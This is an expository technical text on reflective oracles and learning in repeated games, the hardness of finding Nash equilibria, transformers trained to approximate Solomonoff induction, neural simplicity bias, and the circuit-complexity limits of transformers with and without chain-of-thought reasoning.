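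Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that, for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomizing strategy would take with at least some fixed positive probability. The class built on a reflective oracle violates this condition. One of its strategies uses the oracle in round $t$ to predict what the $t$-th program would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so it eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

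Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. If we change the payoffs by small random amounts from a continuous range, two actions almost never have equal values, so rational players don't randomize and fail to learn to predict each other. The positive theorem avoids this because it covers only payoffs that a program can compute, and the oracle can make the values equal by adjusting the cut-offs of programs that run forever. Real agents have noisy payoffs and rounded estimates, so they can't rely on exact ties.

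If the players don't know the rules, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who don't know they are playing matching pennies. One is almost certain that it will get zero reward forever if it ever stops repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other believes the same about departing from constant heads. Both therefore keep to their patterns forever, and the first player wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but its belief keeps it from trying.

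Thompson sampling, which explores more, solves this problem. The player picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all players in a computable game do this with suitable priors, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1 over time, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The strategies are limit computable if the oracle is.

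### Everyone must use the same oracle

These results require all players to consult the same reflective oracle, because players who use different oracles can mispredict each other even if each oracle is consistent. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Each asks the oracle whether the other will keep right with probability above 1/2, then keeps right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. One consistent oracle answers yes to both, another answers no to both, and a third answers both at random. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they crash.

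Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that uses the oracle to predict itself. With several players, the oracle solves part of the problem by selecting an equilibrium before they meet. Meulemans and colleagues describe the shared oracle as a form of "precomputed consistency" and would like to replace it with something that agents could reach without prior coordination.

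### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues developed an alternative in which the oracle answers whether a single predictor $\rho$ gives the next bit $b$ a probability above $p$ after the history $h$. They call $\rho$ a reflective universal inductor. It is a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that can consult the same oracle. They prove that such a predictor exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, but they do not prove that it is unique.

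| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | any program that uses the oracle | the predictor $\rho$ |
| Probability that a program never answers | divided between the outputs 0 and 1 | left out of the prediction |
| Agents' priors | may differ | the same for all |
| Questions per output bit | unlimited | a limit that the program must compute before asking |
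| Planning | endless horizon | a finite number of steps, which can grow over time |

The agents built on this predictor also predict their own actions, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can expect the copy to do whatever it does, so it may cooperate. The Solomonoff prior supports this reasoning because it favors shorter descriptions, and two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated ones take about 2,000. Under suitable conditions, these agents converge to an equilibrium, not necessarily a Nash equilibrium, in which each plays nearly optimally given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its own actions relate to the others'.

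Meulemans and colleagues also disproved the conjecture behind the convergence proof for Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions instead of looking ahead. They constructed a universal machine and a computable environment for which neither Self-AIXI nor any similar agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead ever converges to a best response.

The paper compares $\rho$ to a transformer trained on records of interacting agents, which also predicts their actions without simulating them. But the ideal agents are uncomputable, and the researchers expect practical approximations to violate the grain of truth condition. They leave open whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

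### The complexity of Nash equilibrium

Complexity theory is more informative than these limit theorems about how long it takes to reach an equilibrium. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, when the input is a table of both players' payoffs. A polynomial-time method would therefore yield one for every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but may be slow to solve. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

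Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time training procedure can bring two agents to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, because such a procedure could be used to solve all of those problems. This is a worst-case result, so training may still reach an equilibrium in the games people care about. Agents can also do well against the opponents they actually meet without reaching an equilibrium.

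An approximate equilibrium is somewhat easier to find. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an algorithm that finds one within a margin $\varepsilon$ in $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of actions per player. For a fixed margin, this grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some fixed margin, nearly this much time is necessary if PPAD problems need almost exponential time, which nobody has proved.

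Other equilibria are much easier to find.

| Goal | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, any two-player game | no player gains by changing strategy alone | PPAD-complete |
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum game | the same, where one player's gain is the other's loss | polynomial time |
| Correlated equilibrium | a mediator privately recommends actions, and no player gains by disobeying | polynomial time |
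| Coarse correlated equilibrium | no player gains by ignoring all recommendations and always taking one fixed action | polynomial time |

A traffic light that lets one of two drivers go is a familiar correlated equilibrium. With two players and 10 actions each, finding a correlated equilibrium means choosing 100 nonnegative probabilities that add up to one and satisfy 180 other linear inequalities. Standard linear programming solves this quickly.

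Simple learning rules lead to coarse correlated equilibria without a mediator. One such rule gives more weight to actions that would have earned more in past rounds. With $n$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the player's average payoff after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$ below that of the best fixed action. For 100 actions, the shortfall is at most 0.01 after about 23,000 rounds. If every player uses the rule, the record of their joint play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies also approximate a Nash equilibrium, which is why related methods work well in two-player poker.

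Part of the gap between Nash and correlated equilibria does not depend on unproved assumptions. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that when players at first know only their own payoffs, reaching a Nash equilibrium can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of players, while a correlated equilibrium needs only a polynomial amount.

### Hardness results for the oracles themselves

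Full reflective oracles are provably uncomputable. PPAD contains only computable problems, so PPAD-completeness applies to these oracles only by analogy with Nash equilibria, which also exist because of fixed-point theorems.

For oracles restricted to a finite list of programs, PPAD-hardness follows from a short reduction. Given any two-player game, we write a comparison program for each pair of a player's actions $a$ and $b$. The program runs the opponent's program once to get an action, then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus a term proportional to $a$'s payoff minus $b$'s against that action. Each player's program queries the oracle about these comparisons, keeps the better action each time, and plays the last one left.

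Every program in this construction halts quickly, because the players' programs query the oracle about comparison programs instead of running them. The oracle's rules ensure that both players play only best responses, so any consistent oracle for the list yields a Nash equilibrium of the game. Computing these small oracles is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. It may be harder if the list contains programs that toss many coins, because calculating their output probabilities is itself a difficult counting problem.

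## Neural networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

AIXItl and the logical induction algorithm search for an answer when someone asks for one. A neural network can do most of this work in advance. Researchers adjust its weights on millions of example sequences and then freeze them, after which each prediction takes a limited number of arithmetic operations. This is called amortized inference because the computation spent on training is spread over many predictions. If the training sequences come from random programs, the predictor with the lowest possible training loss is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

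### Why training leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose we have many sources of data and give each source $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to one. For each training sequence, we pick a source at random according to the weights and let it generate $n$ symbols. The network $\rho$ predicts each symbol from the ones before it, without being told which source we picked. The sequences then follow the mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, and the network's expected loss in bits is

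$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x_{1:n})\bigr]=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

$H(\xi)$ is the randomness in the data, which no predictor can avoid. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the number of extra bits the network loses because its predictions differ from those of $\xi$, and it is zero only if they are the same. The best possible network therefore predicts

$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}\;\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

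By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability of source $\nu$ given the symbols seen so far. The network's weights stay fixed, so it must infer from the sequence which sources are likely. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this on coin tosses with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained one model on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule puts the probability of another head at 80% for the first model, because its training included no coin more biased than that, and at 11/12, or about 92%, for the second. On 256 tosses of the 20% and 80% coins, the two transformers differed in total loss by 2.293 bits, compared with 2.290 bits for exact Bayesian predictors that use the two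 training distributions as priors.

Training can also shorten a universal search like Levin's, whose time doubles with each extra bit in the solution's description. As *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* explains, a system that has seen many solutions can assign short codes to the pieces that recur in them. If this cuts a description from 100 bits to 40, the search becomes $2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) times faster.

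### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used random programs as the sources. They wrote a universal machine with seven instructions and 17 output symbols, fed it random instructions, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. We defined the Solomonoff prior by running random programs on a universal machine, so these outputs are samples from a version of that prior with limits on time and memory. When a program's output was too short, they ignored the missing symbols in training, so the target was the rescaled version of the prior.

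Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. One of the four was the LSTM, which can hold information for longer. Each kind of network came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. They trained each network on 64 million sequences. They also trained separate networks on two other kinds of data.

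| Training data | Available comparison | Result on sequences of the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Bits generated by random context trees, up to depth 24 | context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian predictor | the largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | the correct answers | the largest transformer did best |
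| Random programs | an upper limit on the ideal's loss | every network beat the limit, and larger ones did better |

The context tree result shows that a network can learn to average over a huge number of models without being programmed to do so. The result for random programs is much harder to interpret, because nobody can calculate the loss of Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound instead. They removed clearly unnecessary instructions from the program that generated each sequence, then counted $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. A program with 20 instructions left gives a bound of about 56 bits. The actual loss of Solomonoff induction may be far lower, because a shorter program may produce the same output, and because Solomonoff induction adds up the weights of all the programs that do. The networks did well to beat the bound without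 seeing the programs, but nobody knows how close they came to Solomonoff induction.

Most random programs are also dull. Only about 1 in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, so the 64 million training sequences would include about 13,000 irregular ones at that rate. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that instructions need not be chosen uniformly, because almost any computable way of choosing them still gives a universal prior as long as every program remains possible. They built a sampler that produced interesting programs 137 times as often, but did not have time to retrain their networks on its output.

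They then tested the networks trained on random programs on the other two kinds of data. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and the LSTMs transferred best to the context tree data. The baseline was a predictor that guesses uniformly, so the results show that networks learn something reusable from random programs, but not that random programs are better training data than other varied sequences. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) mentions later work by Shinnick and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on procedurally generated data develop separate internal modules for algorithmic reasoning.

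All the networks got worse on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The LSTMs declined gradually, but the transformers failed soon after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times as large as those of the other networks. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the way transformers encode positions, since training included no positions above 256. Context tree weighting does not get worse on longer sequences. A network can therefore match the Bayesian predictor almost perfectly on data like its training data without having learned a method that works on longer sequences.

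### What the theory promises only in the limit

With programs of at most $L$ bits, run for at most $s$ steps, the training target for strings of up to $n$ symbols is based on

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{\substack{|p|\le L\\ U^s(p)\text{ begins with }x}}2^{-|p|}$$

where $U^s(p)$ is what program $p$ has written after $s$ steps. As the three limits grow, this sum rises towards the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network trained on such data converges to Solomonoff induction if all three limits and the number of training sequences grow without bound. The network must also be large enough to represent the answer, and training must find it. They call these last two assumptions unrealistic, and add that the conclusion then follows almost by definition. The theorem also gives no useful rate. A program that needs 1,001 steps to write its first symbol contributes nothing to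 a target with a limit of 1,000.

No single trained network reaches the limit. A network is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument some computable sequence defeats it. Even the time-limited target is hard to reach. A network would naively need about 1,000 layers to follow a program for 1,000 steps, though Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that transformers can sometimes find shortcuts.

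Cryptography adds an obstacle that more training can't remove. The pseudorandom generator described earlier has 2,000 bits of code. Solomonoff induction loses at most about 2,256 bits on its output, while a network of practical size loses about 65,536 bits if the generator is secure. But the chance that a random program is this generator is about $2^{-2000}$, so the failure adds about $2^{-1984}$ bits to the average training loss, which is too little to notice.

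Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied this difference between average and individual performance. Suppose a network's expected loss on the training mixture is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum. For a source $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, they prove that the total expected squared error is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

The exact mixture has only the logarithmic term. The network's extra error, however, is at most $0.69\,\eta$ when averaged over all sources according to their weights.

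For example, let $\eta$ be 0.01 bits and let the source have a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The total squared error of the exact mixture is at most 14. Suppose the source always writes the same sequence, whose opening symbols also have a probability of about one in a million under the mixture. A network could predict perfectly everywhere else but give 50–50 predictions for 10,000 steps after this opening. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the loss, and the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. But the total squared error on this source is 5,000. Li and Teng prove that for the Solomonoff prior there are infinitely many sources on which the error can grow in proportion to $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, so it can double with each extra bit of complexity.

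This is a worst case, and real training need not concentrate its errors on rare tasks. Still, a low average loss is weak evidence of good performance on a rare task. Making the task more common in the training data reduces the penalty. If a group of sources supplies a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, the penalty for that group is of order $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare it was originally. With $\lambda=1\%$ and the same $\eta$, the second term is 1 instead of about 10,500. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic data for important but underrepresented tasks, and to mix program-generated data with real data.

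### Comparisons with exact Bayesian predictions

For most realistic data, nobody can calculate the Bayesian prediction, so it is hard to tell whether a network performs Bayesian inference or uses a shortcut that happens to work. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) therefore recommends artificial tasks with a known exact answer and too many possibilities to memorize. Genewein and colleagues review one such test, in which a coin's bias changes at hidden moments. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total losses were within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's.

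Feder and Urbanke used harder sources, in which observations in one context help with predictions in another. In one experiment, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and the two values changed independently. They randomly reassigned symbols to pairs for each sequence, so the predictor had to learn the assignment. The table shows how much the loss per symbol after 1,024 symbols exceeded that of a predictor that knows all the probabilities.

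| Predictor | Extra loss, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0.0378 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training | 0.0397 and 0.0402 |
| Bayes without knowledge of the pair structure | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.1335 and 0.1430 |

The small transformers learned the symbols' habits but apparently not the hidden pairs. The large ones found nearly everything the ideal finds.

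More surprisingly, the networks also made the mistakes that the ideal predictor would make. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on 64 symbols that stood for pairs in a fixed, known way, then tested it on sequences with the labels shuffled. An exact Bayesian predictor with the original prior can't adapt to the shuffling, because every source in that prior has two independent parts. For one set of sources, a formula based on the prior predicted a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, exact Bayes lost 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. In another test, the probabilities changed partway through a sequence. Bayes' rule implied that a change in both parts would add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as a change in one, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350.

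These predictions used nothing from the trained network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers less direct support, because it fitted its Bayesian model's three free parameters to a transformer's outputs. On linear regression, the fitted model accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions, including in training conditions not used for fitting. It also predicted when a transformer would switch from recalling its training tasks to a more general method.

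Bayesian behaviour can extend to unfamiliar data, but not reliably. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues found that transformers trained on statistical problems often stayed close to standard Bayesian sampling methods when the test data differed from the training data. The failure on long sequences is a case where Bayesian behaviour did not extend. Bayes' rule determines the best predictions on the training mixture, but a network's behaviour outside that mixture also depends on its design.

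### Larger models

Large language models fail at least one test of Bayesian prediction. Genewein and colleagues describe work by Falck and colleagues, who checked a condition that every Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. On average, the next observation should leave the prediction for later ones unchanged. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. After one head, the probability of heads on the next flip is 68%. Another head would raise it to 76.5% and a tail would lower it to 50%, but the average of these, weighted by 68% and 32%, is still 68%. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models of the time. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory requires Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained network. This is correct, but it means we can't use the theory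 alone to predict how Bayesian a given model will be.

Evidence for general prediction ability comes from data compression, since a better predictor can encode the same data in fewer bits. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and speech to 21.0%. The specialized formats reached 61.7% on images (PNG) and 30.3% on speech (FLAC). If the model's weights count as part of the compressed file, a gigabyte of images compresses to about 14,000% of its original size. Text-trained transformers with up to 3.2 million parameters made the images larger even without counting their weights. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small models transfer poorly to kinds of data absent from their training. The large model's success shows that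 it learned patterns not specific to text. That success does not require a mixture over all programs, because neighbouring values in images and sound tend to be similar and a much narrower predictor can exploit that.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a stronger claim, based on a proof that a sum over programs built from a language model never exceeds the Solomonoff prior. But a sum over any subset of programs, even a single one, satisfies this bound, so the bound does not show that the sum is close to the prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the structure in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment came from the program-generated data, and that minimizing log loss does not itself introduce a mixture over programs. The formulas above support this objection. Training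 leads towards a mixture over whatever produced the data, which for a language model is mostly people writing.

Amortization also works for look-ahead, though with some loss of quality. Ruoss and colleagues, whose work Genewein and colleagues describe, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to reproduce the chess program Stockfish's evaluations of 530 million positions. The transformer reached a tournament rating of 2299 without searching future moves, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. With that rating difference, the transformer's expected score against Stockfish is about 9% of the points.

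### Whether networks favour simple functions

The training sources alone determine the best predictions when data is unlimited, but many functions fit limited data equally well, and the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias. The Solomonoff prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so researchers have tested whether ordinary networks have a similar bias before training.

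In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so they used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. A program reads through the string, adds each new pattern to a dictionary, and counts the entries, so repetitive strings have low complexity.

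They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$. Instead, the probability of a function $f$ fell roughly exponentially with its complexity $\tilde K(f)$, within a limit of the form

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This resembles the Solomonoff prior's weighting, with Lempel-Ziv complexity in place of program length.

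To see whether the bias matters, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in one network by drawing the initial weights from a range eight times as wide. They trained this network and a normal one on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made errors, then tested both on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The network with the normal bias did much better than the one with the weakened bias on simple target functions, but both did poorly on very complex ones.

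The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The normal bias almost exactly cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. In the weakened network, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually found a complex one. Because Mingard and colleagues changed the bias directly, this is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and good generalization.

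However, it is evidence for a preference for repetitive functions, which differs from a preference for short programs. The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short program, but a Lempel-Ziv program compresses it no better than coin tosses. Researchers who study transformers often use another measure, average sensitivity, which is how much the output changes on average when one input symbol changes. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) cites findings that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs do and do poorly on parity (whether the number of ones is even). Parity has a very short program, but changing any bit reverses the answer. The paper proposes measuring how well the output withstands noise in all inputs at once, because average sensitivity doesn't fully explain why language models often rely on only a few of their inputs.

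A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a finding that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some noisy data sets that researchers can construct. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the bias depends heavily on the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, and that other choices work better for some tasks. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction will explain much about these preferences. Any real predictor favours short descriptions in some computable language, and engineers influence the choice of language when they design the network.

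## What a transformer can compute, with and without written reasoning

A trained network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction, and circuit complexity lets us study what it could compute within that limit with the best possible weights. A transformer that answers in a single pass through its layers seems able to solve only a small class of problems, although most of the results that rule out particular problems rest on unproved assumptions. If the transformer first writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, the class grows with the number of steps.

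### One pass through the layers

A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates all the vectors at once. For each position, the attention stage averages information from the other positions, weighted by relevance. In language models, a position can use only information from itself and earlier positions. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to predict the next token.

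A transformer has the same number of layers for every input. It does far more computation on a text of 100,000 tokens than on a text of ten, but it does the extra work in parallel. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass.

### TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The classes below all allow a polynomial number of gates.

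| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates |
| NC1 | proportional to $\log n$ | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a shallow circuit count how many of its inputs are 1. No AC0 circuit family can compute majority, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. *LED* (2026) gives the general ordering $\mathrm{NC}^k\subseteq\mathrm{AC}^k\subseteq\mathrm{TC}^k\subseteq\mathrm{NC}^{k+1}$, where circuits at level $k$ have depth of order $(\log n)^k$. TC0 therefore lies inside NC1, which lies inside P. Most researchers believe NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

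### Why a single pass stays in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assume that for an input of $n$ tokens, each vector inside the transformer takes up at most $c\log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. This is enough to store a few position numbers but not the whole text. They then build a circuit that does the same calculation as the transformer:

1. A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit of depth 3 can list them all, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. This covers the comparison of two positions and the small network at each position, whatever functions they compute.
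2. Attention also needs sums over all $n$ positions. Majority gates can add $n$ such numbers, with rounding, in a constant depth $d_\oplus$.
3. A layer uses three lookups and two sums, for a depth of $9+2d_\oplus$. With $d$ layers and an initial lookup for the tokens, the total depth is $3+(9+2d_\oplus)d$.

The formula does not contain $n$, so the circuit's depth is the same for inputs of every length. If $d_\oplus$ were 5, a 100-layer transformer would give a circuit of depth 1,903. The number of gates grows with $n$, but only polynomially.

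Earlier proofs gave only a non-uniform bound, which allows an unrelated circuit for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one program with very little memory can write out all the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the uniformity condition, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the bound to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses. Lower precision makes the transformer weaker. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that a single pass stays within AC0 when each number has a constant number of bits.

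Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism and conjecture that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Each transformer layer handles all positions at once, which lets engineers train transformers at a large scale.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each move rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways. Given a list of moves, we want to find the final arrangement. The order of the moves matters. If the cups start as ABCDE, swapping the first two positions and then the second and third gives BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE.

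The obvious method keeps track of the current order and takes $n$ steps for $n$ moves. A faster method combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 moves and 20 for a million. Each combination needs a small circuit, so the whole circuit has logarithmic depth and the problem is in NC1.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is also complete for NC1, so a constant-depth solution to it would yield constant-depth solutions to every problem in the class. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and the limited precision above can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a TC0 circuit can determine by counting them. Constant-depth circuits can also track three or four cups,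 even though the order of the moves matters in those cases.

Most hardness results concern only the worst inputs, but this one also covers typical lists. Suppose a transformer gave the right answer on 99% of random lists. For any list of moves $g_1,\dots,g_n$, applied from left to right, we could choose random moves $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and give the transformer this list instead:

$$g_1r_1,\quad r_1^{-1}g_2r_2,\quad r_2^{-1}g_3r_3,\quad\dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1}g_nr_n$$

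The new list is completely random, but the inserted moves cancel in the middle, so it has the same effect as the original list followed by $r_n$. We undo $r_n$ to get the answer, then repeat with new random moves and take the most common result. These steps add only constant depth. If a transformer were usually right on random lists of every length, the whole problem would therefore be in non-uniform TC0.

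The same reasoning excludes harder tasks. NL in the table is the class of problems that a program with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess.

| Task | Complete for | Impossible in one pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Track five cups | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether one point of a network can reach another along one-way links | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Decide whether a set of "if A and B, then C" rules and known facts is consistent | P | TC0 ≠ P |
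| Decide whether a logical formula can be true | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | #P, the class of counting problems for NP | no assumption needed |

The last row rests on a 1999 theorem by Eric Allender. He proved that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if a very fast program can describe the circuits. The 2022 paper on transformers and logic shows that a transformer's circuits meet this condition.

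### The separations in 2026

None of the results of autumn 2026 separates TC0 from NC1. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open. The proof that VP differs from VNP does not help, because it covers only algebraic circuits. The lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform that Aaronson reported on November 25 also count arithmetic operations, not threshold gates. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does not affect the exclusions in the table, because none of them assumes it.

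Existing methods prove only that constant-depth threshold circuits need slightly more than a linear number of connections for some simple functions. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a somewhat stronger bound of the same form, for an NC1-complete problem, would separate TC0 from NC1. The larger difficulty, Fortnow writes in *Computational Complexity*, is that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem such as clique.

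If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still be true, but it would no longer rule out a transformer solving the cup problem. Some constant-depth circuits would then solve it, though they might be impractically large.

### Writing out the steps

In chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning one token at a time, running again on the longer text after each token. Each pass is still shallow, but its result becomes an input to the next. In the cup problem, the model can write the current order after every move. To work out the next order, it needs only the last order it wrote and the next move, so a list of 1,024 moves takes 1,024 easy steps.

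Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the class of problems that some transformer solves by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. They prove that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{CoT}(t)\;\subseteq\;\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

where $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ contains what a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) can do in about $t$ steps, and the tilde allows extra logarithmic factors. The square appears because each new token can look back at all the earlier ones.

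| Tokens written | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about $\log n$ | still only problems in TC0 |
| about $n$ | the cup problem, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| about $n^2$ | also whether one point of a network can reach another along one-way links |
| any polynomial number | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | everything a program can compute |

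Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes about $\log n$ tokens of reasoning can solve only problems solvable with logarithmic memory. They had found no concrete problem for which so few steps would help. Later work tightened the limit to TC0.

To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token per step, recording the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. The hard part is working out which symbol the machine reads next, since the transformer has no tape. It has to add up the past moves to find the machine's position, find the last time the machine was there, and look up the symbol it wrote.

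Attention calculates averages, which makes the second task awkward. If the machine is at position 2, its average move is 0.2 after ten moves but 0.5 after four. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with 1 divided by the number of moves, giving (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25). Both pairs point in the direction (2, 1). Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales vectors to a fixed length, makes them identical, so attention can match them.

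The match score for two positions $q$ and $k$ is $(qk+1)/\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}$, which is 1 only if they are equal. For positions 2 and 3 it is 0.99. For positions 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about $5\times10^{-13}$ below 1, and distinguishing it from 1 takes about 41 binary digits. The theorem lets precision grow with the length of the text, but a model that calculates with 16-bit numbers could not use the method for positions that far into a text. The construction also requires a slightly modified normalization and an idealized form of attention that averages equally over the best matches. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

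*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a different construction that needs only constant precision. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token, so it can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates in $T$ tokens. The result is non-uniform, meaning that the transformer may be different for each input length.

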